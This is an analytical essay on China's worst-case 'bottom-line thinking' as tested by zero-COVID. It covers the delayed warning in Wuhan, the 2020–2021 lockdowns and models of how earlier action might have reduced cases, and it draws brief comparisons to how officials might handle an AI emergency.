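# Zero-COVID as a test of China's bottom-line approach to risk, and what it suggests for an AI emergency

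## What bottom-line thinking is and how it was applied to COVID-19

Since the early years of his rule, Xi Jinping, General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, has told officials to practice bottom-line thinking (底线思维, *dixian siwei*), which means identifying the worst outcome, preparing for it and keeping it from happening. He has applied the phrase to the economy, disease and the army's readiness for war. COVID-19, which appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, was the hardest test of the idea up to then. From early 2020 until December 2022, the government tried to end every outbreak inside China, a policy that most people outside the country call zero-COVID.

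Xi has also named artificial intelligence as a field in which officials should prevent major risks. During the pandemic, Chinese officials faced a fast and unfamiliar hazard under orders to prevent the worst. The comparison is imperfect, but their response may hint at how they would handle an emergency caused by an AI system.

### The doctrine

The Chinese word 底线, literally "bottom line", is closer to a floor, a level below which things must not fall, than to the last figure in an account. Official translators often avoid the literal phrase. Beijing Review's *Safeguarding National Security* (2020), for example, uses "worst-case scenario thinking". The Chinese text of a bilingual glossary entry, Xi'an International Studies University's *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), describes someone who calculates risks carefully, estimates the worst that could happen and accepts it. The idea predates Xi Jinping,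 and Kong (2022), in *论毛泽东对底线思维的探索与思考*, traced it to Mao Zedong, who wanted policy to start from the worst possibility.

The main source for Xi's own usage is *习近平关于防范风险挑战、应对突发事件论述摘编* (2020), an official collection of 404 excerpts on risk and emergencies. In December 2013 he told a conference on the economy to prepare for the bad case in everything and strive for the best result. The dangers he had in mind were slowing growth, local government debt, shadow banking and mass protests. In July 2017 he put it more strongly, saying to start from the very worst case and prepare as fully as possible, while still working for the best.

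Neither version specifies which of the many possible disasters officials should prioritize. Xi did so on 5 January 2018, when he explained what he called its "fundamental meaning". He said officials should guard against all risks, but above all against those that could delay or interrupt the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", the Party's name for its long-term national project. To illustrate, he said that a barrel with one short stave cannot be full, but one with a hole in its base holds no water at all.

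Bottom-line thinking is close to the maximin rule in decision theory, under which a person chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. But Xi also wants the best result, and he has not said how to trade that against avoiding the worst. In October 2015 he told the Party to prevent major risks or else be able to withstand them and come through, so he has not insisted on prevention alone. In an epidemic, prevention means stopping the spread, and withstanding the risk means using vaccines, drugs and hospital beds to reduce the harm from infection.

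Bottom-line thinking is part of a wider doctrine, comprehensive national security (总体国家安全观), which Xi set out in April 2014. The doctrine extends security beyond armies and borders to the economy, culture, society and other fields, all under Party leadership. Its purpose is the people's security, and its root is political security, by which Xi means first of all the safety of Party rule. In January 2016 he said that if officials respond too late, small risks grow into large ones, local risks into systemic ones, and economic or social trouble into political trouble that can end up endangering the Party's hold on power. On this view, an epidemic is a political risk as well as a health problem. Yet Xi did not tell officials to bring biosecurity into the national security system until February 2020, when Wuhan was already under lockdown.

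### Two speeches before the pandemic

In the January 2018 speech, Xi listed 16 risks in eight areas and warned about disease. Xi (2020), in *构建起强大的公共卫生体系 为维护人民健康提供有力保障*, a speech to health experts on 2 June 2020, quoted his earlier warning that officials must stay alert to "major infectious diseases like SARS" and guard strictly against them. SARS is the coronavirus disease that caused an epidemic in China in 2003.

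The speech did warn about disease, but the warning is easy to overstate because disease was only one of sixteen items on the list. Two days later, a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, *一以贯之增强忧患意识、防范风险挑战* (2018), summed up the list as risks in economic development, social stability, natural disasters "and other areas".

A year later, on 21 January 2019, Xi devoted a whole speech to bottom-line thinking and major risks. He spoke to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Xinhua's official summary, *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, lists seven fields that he covered: politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the Party itself. Epidemics are not among them. The summary mentions medicine and health once, alongside social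 security and food safety, among the services that officials should run well to keep society stable. It is not a transcript, so Xi may have said more about disease.

The published summary of Xi's speech on worst cases, given less than a year before the outbreak in Wuhan, mentions AI law but not epidemics. Under science and technology, Xi called for a system of monitoring and early warning, and for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving, drones and service robots. The summary does not cover what these laws should contain. At a Politburo study session on AI three months earlier, in October 2018, Xi had said more bluntly that Chinese research on AI safety was fairly weak and that policy and law lagged behind. He wanted a mechanism to monitor AI for danger and give early warning, so that the technology would stay "safe, reliable and controllable".

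In the 2019 speech, Xi also called preventing major risks a political duty of Party committees and governments at every level, and he made each one answerable for failures in the area it governed.

### How the leadership spoke about the virus

In *在统筹推进新冠肺炎疫情防控和经济社会发展工作部署会议上的讲话*, a speech on 23 February 2020, Xi (2020) said he first gave instructions on the outbreak on 7 January, at a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, which he chairs. On 20 January he ordered officials to put people's lives and health first.

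Xi's language escalated in February. On 3 February he told the Standing Committee that the epidemic was "a major test" of China's system and capacity for governance, and he admitted that reserves of protective clothing and other key supplies were seriously inadequate. On 12 February he called on the committee to win a "people's war" against the disease, according to a dated list of his instructions in the Shaanxi Association of Higher Education's *习近平总书记关于疫情防控工作重要讲话重要指示批示资料汇编* (2020). "People's war" is a term from Mao's military thought for a war in which the whole population takes part.

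The China analyst Manoj Kewalramani, in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022), took the phrase "people's war" as a sign that the leaders saw the challenge as existential. That may be right, but the phrase is weak evidence, because Xi had already called for a people's war on drugs in 2015 and on pollution in 2018. He had also described food safety, in 2013, as a major test of the Party's ability to govern.

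On 2 March 2020, he called the COVID-19 outbreak the fastest-spreading, most widespread and hardest-to-control public health emergency since the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, in a text that Southeast University (2020) reprinted for its Party study groups. On 22 May, he told delegates to the national legislature that the country could protect lives and health "at any cost".

In the June speech to health experts, Xi called sudden infectious diseases a major biosecurity problem and said officials must strengthen bottom-line thinking and guard against major health risks at all times. Later in the speech, he used the phrase "bottom-line thinking" again about the diplomatic struggle over the pandemic.

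But the policy was never entirely "at any cost". As early as 17 February 2020, the State Council, China's cabinet, wanted measures that varied with local risk so that people could return to work, and Xi's meeting on 23 February was about combining epidemic control with economic growth. Kewalramani argues that these goals conflicted from the start and that the central leadership sent mixed messages about them. How far bottom-line thinking caused the policy is a separate question.

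### Zero-COVID and dynamic clearing

Zero-COVID was the policy of ending every outbreak instead of tolerating some spread. Officials locked down neighbourhoods or whole cities, tested entire populations, traced contacts, and controlled movement with health codes on mobile phones. They built makeshift hospitals and quarantine sites and kept most foreign travellers out. In the first two years, they eased restrictions only after new infections had stopped. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, that meant roughly two weeks without a reported case.

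Dynamic clearing (动态清零) is the official name for the later policy. The aim was to find each outbreak and stop it quickly, without promising that no case would ever appear. The difference between stopping outbreaks and preventing every case became important in 2022, when officials loosened the meaning of "zero".

Kewalramani also set out the worst case the policy was meant to prevent. Mass infection would overwhelm the hospitals and many people would die. Economic and social instability could follow, and the Party could lose its legitimacy. This is his reconstruction, but it follows the same sequence as the chain of risks Xi described in 2016.

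The dates below for the first days in Wuhan and the end of zero-COVID come from *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better* (2026), by the political scientist Dali Yang.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Officials in Wuhan decide to close the Huanan seafood market and begin an emergency programme | Yang |
| 7 and 20 January 2020 | Xi gives his first instructions, by his own account | Xi |
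| 23 January 2020 | The central government announces the lockdown of Wuhan | Kewalramani |
| 25 January 2020 | The Standing Committee decides to set up a central leading group for the epidemic | Xi |
| 20 February 2020 | About 760 million people face residential lockdowns of varying strictness | Kewalramani |
| Late March 2020 | Hubei lifts outbound travel limits everywhere except Wuhan; China suspends entry for foreign visitors | Kewalramani |
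| June–August 2020 | Beijing ends an outbreak centred on the Xinfadi market, which partly reopens in mid-August | Kewalramani |
| 2021 | China vaccinates on a large scale but keeps its containment measures; health authorities aim to end outbreaks in two weeks instead of four to six | Kewalramani |
| March–May 2022 | Shanghai tries targeted closures, then locks down the whole city; on 17 May it counts as free of community spread | Kewalramani |
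| June 2022 | Xi, in Wuhan, calls temporary economic damage acceptable for the sake of lives and health | Kewalramani |
| December 2022 | China abandons zero-COVID | Yang |
| 8 January 2023 | China downgrades its legal controls on COVID-19 to those for an ordinary Class B infectious disease | Yang |

### In what sense the hazard was new

Chinese planners had foreseen a disease like COVID-19. They remembered SARS, and Yang notes that a national drill in July 2019 simulated the arrival of a novel coronavirus from abroad.

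On 2 March 2020, more than five weeks into the Wuhan lockdown, Xi listed what scientists still did not fully understand about this particular virus: its source and host, its routes of transmission, how it caused disease, how dangerous it was, how to treat it, and whether patients who recovered would suffer lasting effects. Chinese laboratories had settled some other points quickly. Xi said in June that they had identified the pathogen in eight days and refined a test kit in sixteen. But officials could not tell from a genome sequence how the disease would spread through a city. In the same speech, Xi said that COVID-19 had spread far faster and wider than SARS or MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome, a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012) and was far harder to control.

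The virus then changed while the policy was in force. The Omicron variant, which drove the outbreaks of 2022, differed from the original virus in how easily it spread and how often it killed. Officials therefore faced a new threat twice, first in Wuhan and again two years later, when they had a settled policy and a record of success to defend. A general plan for epidemics could include isolating patients and tracing contacts, but officials could not learn from it how well these measures would work against a given strain or how many years they would have to continue them.

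Xi treated AI similarly in his speeches of 2018 and 2019, naming it as an area of danger without specifying a particular accident. But doctors had already fought viruses related to SARS-CoV-2, while a failure of an advanced AI system may not resemble anything people have dealt with before.

### Six questions for a worst-case doctrine

Officials ordered to prepare for the worst may still behave in different ways once an emergency begins. Six questions help judge how they will behave, in a pandemic or any other emergency where leaders reason from the worst case.

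1. Do officials notice the danger? The first signs of a disaster often look ordinary, and someone has to report them upwards. Xi made much the same point in June 2020 when he said that the key to early detection, reporting, isolation and treatment was detection.

2. Do they act on it? Preparation on paper is of little use if nobody with the authority to close a market or a city will do so on incomplete evidence.

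3. Do they keep their measures in proportion? During the floods of July 2020 Xi said that it was better to prepare and not need the preparations than to need them and not have them. This is sound advice about rescue teams and stores of supplies. It is poorer advice about confining people to their homes, which does harm on every day that it lasts.

4. Do they adjust? The worst case in the first month may no longer be the worst case two years later, when vaccines exist and the virus has changed. Someone has to make the estimate again and be free to report a different answer.

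5. Do they have a way out? Two weeks without a case was a workable rule for reopening a province. It was no rule for ending the whole policy while the virus still circulated abroad. In May 2020 Xi warned officials in Shanxi province not to let all their earlier efforts go to waste, and that argument gets stronger the longer a policy has run, whether or not the policy still makes sense.

6. Do they learn? Xi told officials in February 2020 to draw lessons and repair the weaknesses that the outbreak had exposed. Yang argues that this turned the early failures into a technical programme of better laws and institutions, and drew attention away from the political incentives behind them, above all the priority that officials gave to stability and control from the top.

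## Why the early warning failed in Wuhan

After SARS, the Chinese government built a system to report unusual illnesses from hospitals to Beijing within hours. When one appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the director of the national disease control centre learned of it from social media. By then, doctors had noticed the danger and laboratories had identified a new coronavirus. The public did not learn that the virus spread between people until 20 January 2020.

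### The reporting system

During the SARS epidemic, local leaders were reluctant to share bad news, which slowed the national response. A new system, which began in 2004, let hospitals report directly to the central government. According to The New Zealand Herald, when a hospital entered a patient's details into a computer, health officers in Beijing could see the report at once.

*Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* (Vlieg, Fanoy and colleagues, 2017) describes China's reporting rules. Clinicians had to fill in a standard online form within two hours of diagnosis for the most dangerous diseases and within 24 hours for the others. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) and its local counterparts could each see the cases from their own area.

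Doctors cannot report a new disease by name, so the government added a category called "pneumonia of unknown etiology", meaning unknown cause. It covered patients with a fever of at least 38 degrees, signs of pneumonia on a scan, a normal or low white-cell count, no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics, and no other diagnosis to explain the illness. A single case would trigger an automatic text message to the county CDC, whose staff would then investigate and test for avian flu, SARS and MERS. According to Swaine (2020), in *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, hospitals had twelve hours to gather experts and had to report at once if the experts could not identify the disease.

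In practice, before anyone filled in the form, a doctor took the case to a supervisor, the supervisor took it to a director, and the director could take it to a committee, which decided whether to report it. Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, checked how this worked in two hospitals in Anhui province in 2016. Over three months they found 335 patients who met the definition, none of whom the hospitals had reported to the national system. In 76 percent of the interviews about these patients, the doctor responsible did not know that the system existed.

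The pilot covered only two hospitals, neither of them in Wuhan, but it also helps explain why the authorities had not made reporting easier. During an avian flu outbreak in 2013, they let doctors skip the committee, and 1,118 reports came in within five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. Laboratories could not cope, and the authorities brought the committee back. Xiang and colleagues calculated that full reporting would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year. The warning system for new lung diseases was therefore weak before any official in Wuhan had a reason to hide an outbreak.

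### Drills and confidence

Yang recounts that after Xi warned about disease in January 2018, the national legislature inspected disease control in eight provinces and regions and found weak local centres, unstable funding and poor coordination between departments.

More than 8,200 officials took part in the national online drill of July 2019, the largest of its kind since SARS. (The New Zealand Herald credits it to China CDC, and Yang to the National Health Commission, the ministry above it.) In the scenario, a traveller arrived from abroad with a fever and set off a temperature monitor, and the officials had to find the other passengers, identify the virus and notify Beijing. Officials in Hubei also ran tabletop and field drills for an imported case of MERS before the Military World Games, which Wuhan hosted that autumn.

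All of these scenarios began with a disease from abroad. Officials practised detecting it on arrival, when a report would not embarrass anyone in the city. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that they practised for an unknown disease that started in their own hospitals and would be reported first to local leaders.

In spring 2019 George Gao, the director of China CDC, said he was "very confident" that China would not have another event like SARS, citing its reporting system. He had some grounds for this, since the system had helped in the 2013 avian flu outbreak. In November 2019 China CDC also alerted the public to pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases, though plague was a known disease already on the list of notifiable diseases.

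### The last week of December

Doctors in Wuhan were the first to suspect something was wrong. On 16 December, Ai Fen, at Wuhan Central Hospital, saw a patient whose fever did not respond to any medicine. Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor at another hospital, found the same pneumonia in three members of one family and alerted the authorities on 27 December, according to Huang in *China’s Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*. The district CDC sent investigators. After four more patients followed, all workers at the Huanan seafood market, Zhang alerted the authorities again on 29 December, more worried that the disease could pass between people.

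Genetic evidence arrived the same week. Doctors had sent lung fluid from a market worker to Vision Medicals, a genomics company in southern China. By 27 December the company had assembled most of the genome of a virus strikingly similar to SARS, according to the Associated Press report *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). It sent the data to the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences in Beijing and sent an executive to warn the Wuhan health commission, but it did not go public. Two other commercial laboratories reached the same conclusion and also kept quiet, according to The Japan Times (2020).

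On 28 December Lili Ren, a virologist at the academy, submitted one sequence to GenBank, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health, according to The Hill's *Chinese lab sequenced COVID-19 two weeks before authorities disclosed findings*. GenBank's staff had no wish to hide it, but they checked submissions for technical problems, not for their importance to public health, and so missed the warning. They asked Ren for more information on 31 December and never received it, according to a US official's letter quoted in South China Morning Post's *China delayed publication of Covid-19 gene sequence in early days of pandemic*. The virologist Jesse Bloom told The San Juan Daily Star that the sequence would have strongly suggested the cause of the pneumonia to anyone who reviewed it.

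By 30 December Wuhan's local disease control offices had counted 25 cases, though one should have been enough to set off the national alert. Hospitals were used to deferring to local health officials about awkward infections, and those officials withheld the cases from the alert system. Some doctors also said later that they had been unsure how to report an illness that was not on the standard list.

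That day the Wuhan health commission sent hospitals two urgent internal notices. Somebody leaked the first on WeChat within about 12 minutes. When a reporter later asked Gao how he had learned of the outbreak, he said, "Everyone saw it on the internet." Gao asked the head of the Wuhan CDC why the agency had gone so many days without using the reporting system. The National Health Commission ordered experts to Wuhan that night.

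Also on 30 December, Ai Fen shared a patient's test report with colleagues, and Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, passed it on to former classmates. The authorities reprimanded both. Police had Li sign a statement admitting he had made a false claim that disturbed public order. They disciplined eight people for spreading rumours, and national television broadcast the news on 2 January. Li caught the virus and died in February, and the authorities cleared his name only after a public outcry. Yang points out that Ai and Li did not fully understand the outbreak when they wrote. Their messages were useful as a warning to other doctors to be careful, but those doctors learned from the punishments to say nothing.

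### Two weeks with almost no new cases

On 31 December the Wuhan health commission announced 27 cases of pneumonia. It called the disease preventable and controllable and reported no clear sign of spread between people. The experts from Beijing, who learned of the laboratory results on arrival, pressed the city to shut the Huanan market, which closed on 1 January. Workers then disinfected the market, which made the source of the virus harder to trace.

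On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples and forbade them to publish without permission. Officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release and let four state laboratories confirm the result. Safety is a good reason to move samples, but not to withhold a gene sequence, which cannot infect anyone. A team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the full genome by 2 January. By 5 January two more government laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's in Shanghai had done the same, and Zhang had warned the commission that the virus was probably infectious. Meanwhile, scientists in Thailand found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

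Zhang Yongzhen was the first to make the virus's genome sequence public, on 11 January, when he told Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, to put it online. The state laboratories published their sequences the next day. The authorities later closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

Wuhan's officials had also changed how they counted cases. From 3 January they accepted a case only if the patient had been to the market or had close contact with another patient who had. The rule was circular, because officials counted only people with a link to the market in the belief that it was the source, and the count then seemed to confirm that belief. On 12 January the Hubei health commission began requiring city and provincial experts to confirm each case before it would approve a report, a stricter version of the committee review that had discouraged reporting for years.

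The Associated Press found that internal China CDC bulletins showed no new cases from 5 to 17 January (*China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). Its reporters could not establish whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them. Huang cites China CDC officials who say that Wuhan did enter some cases between 3 and 10 January, but that the direct reporting system then stopped working for two weeks.

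The quiet period overlapped with the year's main political meetings, which the city held from 6 to 10 January and the province from 11 to 17 January. The Wuhan health commission issued no reports on the outbreak during the city's meetings and kept reporting no new cases during the province's. The timing suggests a motive but does not prove one. The official count on 11 January was 41 cases, but researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that 1,723 people in Wuhan had developed symptoms by 12 January.

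The strongest evidence of spread between people was in the hospitals, where staff were falling ill. At least seven health workers had caught the virus by 11 January, when the Wuhan health commission said that none had. Zhongnan Hospital sent provincial leaders three reports calling the illness highly infectious. But a second team of experts from Beijing, which arrived on 8 January, did not hear about the infected staff and did not visit Zhongnan, although the hospital's president was waiting for them.

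Gao may have known more than the team did. On 8 January he told Robert Redfield, head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that the virus was spreading between people, according to two people familiar with Redfield's account of the call. Neither man warned the public.

### Private alarm and public calm

On 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China. Wuhan officials had no control over Thailand's reporting, and leaders in Beijing reacted quickly. On 14 January Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a leaked memo, he called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS, said that clusters of cases suggested the virus might be spreading between people, and told every locality to prepare for a pandemic.

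Much of the response was sound worst-case planning. China CDC moved to its highest level of emergency response on 15 January. The National Health Commission sent out 63 pages of instructions on finding and isolating patients, and officials distributed test kits and loosened the criteria for a case. But the instructions were marked as internal. Also on 15 January, Li Qun, the head of China CDC's emergency centre and a co-author of the Anhui pilot, said on state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. On 18 January, 40,000 families in Wuhan gathered for a New Year banquet.

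Once officials looked for cases, Wuhan announced four new ones on 18 January, 17 the next day and 136 the day after. In Shenzhen, a team led by the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung had already found the virus in a family that had visited Wuhan, and then in a relative who had not been there. Yuen said he had informed CDC offices at every level, but his report did not appear in the national figures.

Ma then sent a third team to Wuhan. It included Yuen and was led by Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for helping to expose SARS. Zhong had already written on the train that the virus was certainly spreading between people. On 19 January local officials admitted to the team that one patient had infected about 14 hospital workers. The experts briefed Premier Li Keqiang in Beijing the next morning, and Zhong announced on television that evening that the virus passed from person to person. Xi made his first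 public comments on the outbreak the same day.

### Who or what was to blame

The leadership blamed local concealment and later dismissed the party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei. The evidence against local officials is strong, especially that they kept infected staff from the visiting experts. But the order against publishing came from Beijing. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said he could disclose information only after being authorised. His claim was self-serving, but it is consistent with the fact that China CDC also had to wait for permission to warn the public. Swaine, writing in June 2020, found no clear proof that officials had covered up an outbreak they knew to be deadly and highly contagious. He thought rigid procedures and a habit of suppressing unauthorised talk might explain most of what happened.

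Central caution matters most for the six days after 14 January, because by then Beijing was preparing for a pandemic. Some public health experts defend the wait. Ray Yip, who once ran the US disease control office in China, called it "not an unreasonable delay". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that if officials raise a false alarm, people may ignore the next one. That is a fair argument for staying silent when the evidence is thin, but a weaker one for telling the public that the risk was low while hospitals received orders to open fever clinics.

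Divided authority made both problems worse. China CDC had the experts but was only a technical body under the National Health Commission. Local CDCs answered in practice to local governments, and Hubei's party secretary outranked Ma. Huang told The Japan Times that Ma needed Zhong's findings as political cover before he could press the top leaders to act. Officials will respond slowly in a system that needs someone of Zhong's standing to confirm what hospital doctors already know.

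Honest error also contributed. Shao Yiming, a virologist at China CDC, thought Wuhan's leaders expected the outbreak to fade as small clusters of avian flu had done. The first visiting experts looked for severe pneumonia in people with a link to the market, so they missed mild cases and people infected elsewhere. This approach was reasonable on 31 December but no longer so by the second week of January. By then front-line doctors had evidence against it, but officials had set up the case count so that this evidence would not appear.

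Yang argues that China had the data, but officials and experts put too much weight on the market and too little on spread between people, while their superiors put stability first. This seems right to me for the period up to 13 January, when the scientific mistake and the political controls reinforced each other. It explains less about the following week, when the health leadership had largely corrected the mistake but still did not tell the public.

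### What earlier action might have saved

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay is by Shengjie Lai and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2020. The figures in the University of Southampton's *Early and combined interventions crucial in tackling Covid-19 spread in China* (2020) come from their March 2020 preprint. They simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities with a standard model that moves people from susceptible to exposed, infected and removed. They used mobile phone data to estimate how much people travelled and mixed, and the time between first symptoms and confirmation to estimate how quickly officials isolated patients. They then simulated introducing the whole set of measures (travel bans, isolation of cases and social distancing) earlier or later.

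Two other modelling studies used different methods. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the effects of Wuhan’s lockdown during COVID-19, China*, fitted a regression to the number of people who left Wuhan in late January and the number of early cases elsewhere. *Analysis and prediction of the coronavirus disease epidemic in China* describes a simulation of individual people.

| Source | Change in timing | Estimated effect on cases |
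|---|---|---|
| University of Southampton | All measures 1, 2 or 3 weeks earlier | 66, 86 or 95 percent fewer in China |
| University of Southampton | All measures 1, 2 or 3 weeks later | 3-fold, 7-fold or 18-fold increase in China |
| Yuan and colleagues | Wuhan lockdown 3 days earlier | 30.8 to 48.6 percent fewer outside Wuhan |
| Yuan and colleagues | Wuhan lockdown 3 days later | 34.6 percent more outside Wuhan |
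| *Analysis and prediction of the coronavirus disease epidemic in China* | National measures 1 or 2 days later | 32.1 or 73.4 percent more in China |
| *Analysis and prediction of the coronavirus disease epidemic in China* | Hubei lockdown 1 or 2 days earlier | 7.7 or 11.6 percent fewer in other provinces |

Days mattered in each model, but by different amounts. In Lai's model, cases grow roughly threefold in a week. At the 32 percent daily rise in the simulation of individuals, they would grow about sevenfold in the same time.

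Lai's figures have other limits. Johns Hopkins' review *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* notes that the model assumes perfect isolation of every detected case, which may exaggerate the benefit of finding cases early. The model also implies that China detected more than half of all infections, so the real epidemic was probably larger. Rowland Kao pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to preprint on the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* that older people, who were at most risk, use mobile phones less.

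Three weeks before the Wuhan lockdown, on 2 January, officials knew of only a few dozen cases, and it is hard to imagine any government closing a city of 11 million people on that evidence. By 16 January, one week before the lockdown and two days after Ma's teleconference, Beijing knew enough to act, so the 66 percent figure for that date is more useful. But that figure is an estimate for the full set of restrictions, and an honest public warning alone would probably have achieved less.

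Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, said in the same set of reactions that acting earlier is better only if the sole aim is to keep the first epidemic small. He said a fuller analysis would also count the social and economic costs of the restrictions and what the virus would do in the long run.

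## How the state locked down and what the lockdowns achieved, 2020–2021

On 22 January 2020, two days after Zhong Nanshan's announcement on television, Xi Jinping ordered tight limits on movement out of Wuhan and the rest of Hubei. According to *The Myth of Authoritarian Superiority* (Huang, 2021), leading public health experts had convinced him that the situation was "extremely grim". At about 2 a.m. the next day, Wuhan's authorities announced that the city's airports and railway stations would close to departing passengers at 10 a.m., but some five million people had already left.

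### What officials knew when they closed Wuhan

By 22 January officials knew that the virus was spreading between people and had reached other cities and countries. They had no vaccine or specific drug for it. SARS, the closest precedent, had killed 813 of roughly 8,400 patients, about one in ten. The Lunar New Year fell on 25 January, and people in China normally make about three billion journeys in the 40 days around it.

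The authorities did not know how many people had caught the virus or how often it killed. Even later estimates of infections differ widely. Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2021), in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, estimated that Wuhan had about 21,000 infections from 1 to 22 January, of which the authorities had found one in twenty. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, estimated about 118,000 in the city by 22 January, and the two studies' uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

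The estimates of how fast the virus spread are closer together. Epidemiologists measure this with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Read and colleagues estimated it at 3.11 and Chinazzi and colleagues at 2.57. An epidemic shrinks once R falls below 1, so a government has to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of transmissions. For an R of 3.11 that is 68 percent, which would be hard to achieve with hand-washing and advice alone.

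Chinazzi and colleagues also estimated that infections doubled every 4.2 days. At that rate, a government that waited two weeks for better data on the death rate would have faced about ten times as many infections when it finally acted. It could lift an unnecessary lockdown, but it could not reverse the spread of the virus through every province. This is a good argument for drastic action on limited evidence, even without a precise death rate. But it mainly supports a lockdown to gain time to learn, so it gets weaker as the facts come in. A lockdown is also not fully reversible, because patients may die when hospitals are closed to them.

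### Command, hospitals and neighbourhoods

*Fighting Covid-19*, a white paper published by the State Council Information Office in June 2020, is the Chinese government's own account. It defends the Party's record and covers the first weeks of January only briefly, but it is useful for the sequence of orders and the scale of the effort.

On 20 January the State Council placed the disease in Class B of the infectious disease law but ordered the stricter controls of Class A, the class for plague and cholera. Between 23 and 29 January every mainland province declared the highest level of public health emergency. The Party's new central leading group for the epidemic, led by Premier Li Keqiang, first met on 26 January. A separate steering group went to Hubei on 27 January to supervise local officials, and a body under the State Council coordinated ministries and supplies. Provinces, cities and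 counties set up command centres led by their top Party and government officials.

According to Huang, the sudden closure of Wuhan set off a panic. Patients crowded into fever clinics that lacked beds and test kits, and many who could not get a diagnosis or treatment died at home. The first outside medical teams left for Hubei on 24 January, and 346 teams with 42,600 workers eventually went. Builders finished two hospitals, each with more than 1,000 beds, within days. By the white paper's figures, the number of beds for severe cases rose from about 1,000 to more than 9,100.

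People with mild cases who stayed at home could infect their families, so the city turned stadiums and exhibition centres into 16 temporary treatment centres with about 14,000 beds. From 2 February it moved confirmed cases, suspected cases, people with a fever and close contacts into designated facilities. Faster testing helped, as Hubei's capacity rose from 300 samples a day early in the epidemic to more than 50,000 by mid-April, and the wait for a result fell from two days to between four and six hours.

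Outside the hospitals, the lockdown depended mostly on people guarding the gates of residential compounds. In Wuhan, guards controlled every compound around the clock. Residents could leave only for essential medical needs or epidemic work, and community workers bought their food. Officials screened the city's 4.21 million households twice.

Elsewhere the rules varied from street to street. The New York Times estimated that residential lockdowns covered at least 760 million people, based on announcements by provinces and major cities, in a report that the NZ Herald reprinted in February 2020. That figure includes people who only passed a checkpoint at the entrance to their building. The New York Times' *Coronavirus Live Updates* (2020) reports that at least 150 million people faced limits on how often they could leave home.

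Neighbourhood committees enforced these rules through "grid management", a system that divides the country into small sections and assigns people to watch each one. Zhejiang, a province of nearly 60 million, enlisted 330,000 grid workers. They took temperatures, logged movements and turned outsiders away. Authorities also paid people to report neighbours who broke quarantine, according to NPR's *Restrictions And Rewards* (2020).

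New confirmed cases peaked on 31 January outside Hubei and on 4 February within it. On 18 March China reported no new domestic cases for the first time, and on 8 April Wuhan reopened after 76 days.

### How the emergency became a routine

By late March the main danger came from abroad. On 25 March, 23 provinces reported imported cases, and three days later the ban on foreign visitors took effect. From 1 April customs officers tested arrivals at every port of entry. Inside the country, officials classed each county or district as low, medium or high risk and set its restrictions accordingly. When Hubei reopened, people needed a green health code on their phones to leave the province. On 7 May the State Council issued guidelines for controlling the virus "on an ongoing basis".

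Mass testing began that same month. After finding six new cases in one residential community, Wuhan set out to test nearly ten million people in ten days. Between 15 and 22 May it raised its capacity from about 114,000 tests a day to nearly 1.5 million by pooling, which means mixing samples from several people in one tube. A negative result clears everyone in the tube, and after a positive one the laboratory tests each person again separately. Pooling saves the most tests when infections are rare. With ten samples to a tube, a laboratory needs about one test for every ten people if one person in 10,000 is infected, but about one for every two if 5 percent are.

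In June 2020, officials responded to an outbreak at Beijing's Xinfadi market by closing dozens of apartment complexes, tracing and quarantining contacts and testing widely, but they left most neighbourhoods, shops and restaurants open, The New York Times (2020) reported. Huang calls this the "Beijing model" and says it became the standard response across the country. Officials could act quickly. In December 2020, more than 1,000 disease control staff in Beijing, along with police and local officials, took 140 hours to identify the first case in a cluster of about a dozen. In January 2021, Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province, tested more than ten million residents in three days.

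Other places copied the closures without Beijing's resources. That same month Tonghua, in the north-east, sealed 400,000 people in their homes and had 800 volunteers to deliver supplies. Within a week people were struggling to find food. In May 2021 the city of Lu'an found three cases, none of them severe, tested more than a million people and then ordered them all to test again. Local officials could lose their posts over an outbreak, so they had little reason to try lighter measures.

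The more contagious Delta variant tested this system in the second half of 2021. By early August it had reached nearly half the country, according to a Bloomberg report that Kewalramani cites. Health authorities responded with faster testing and lockdowns of smaller areas. They did not treat vaccination as a replacement for these measures, and officials said vaccines were no "talisman". The approach still contained outbreaks, but it took more effort. China ended the year with its worst week since the first epidemic, and the city of Xi'an entered its tenth day of lockdown on 1 January 2022.

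### What the travel ban and the other measures achieved

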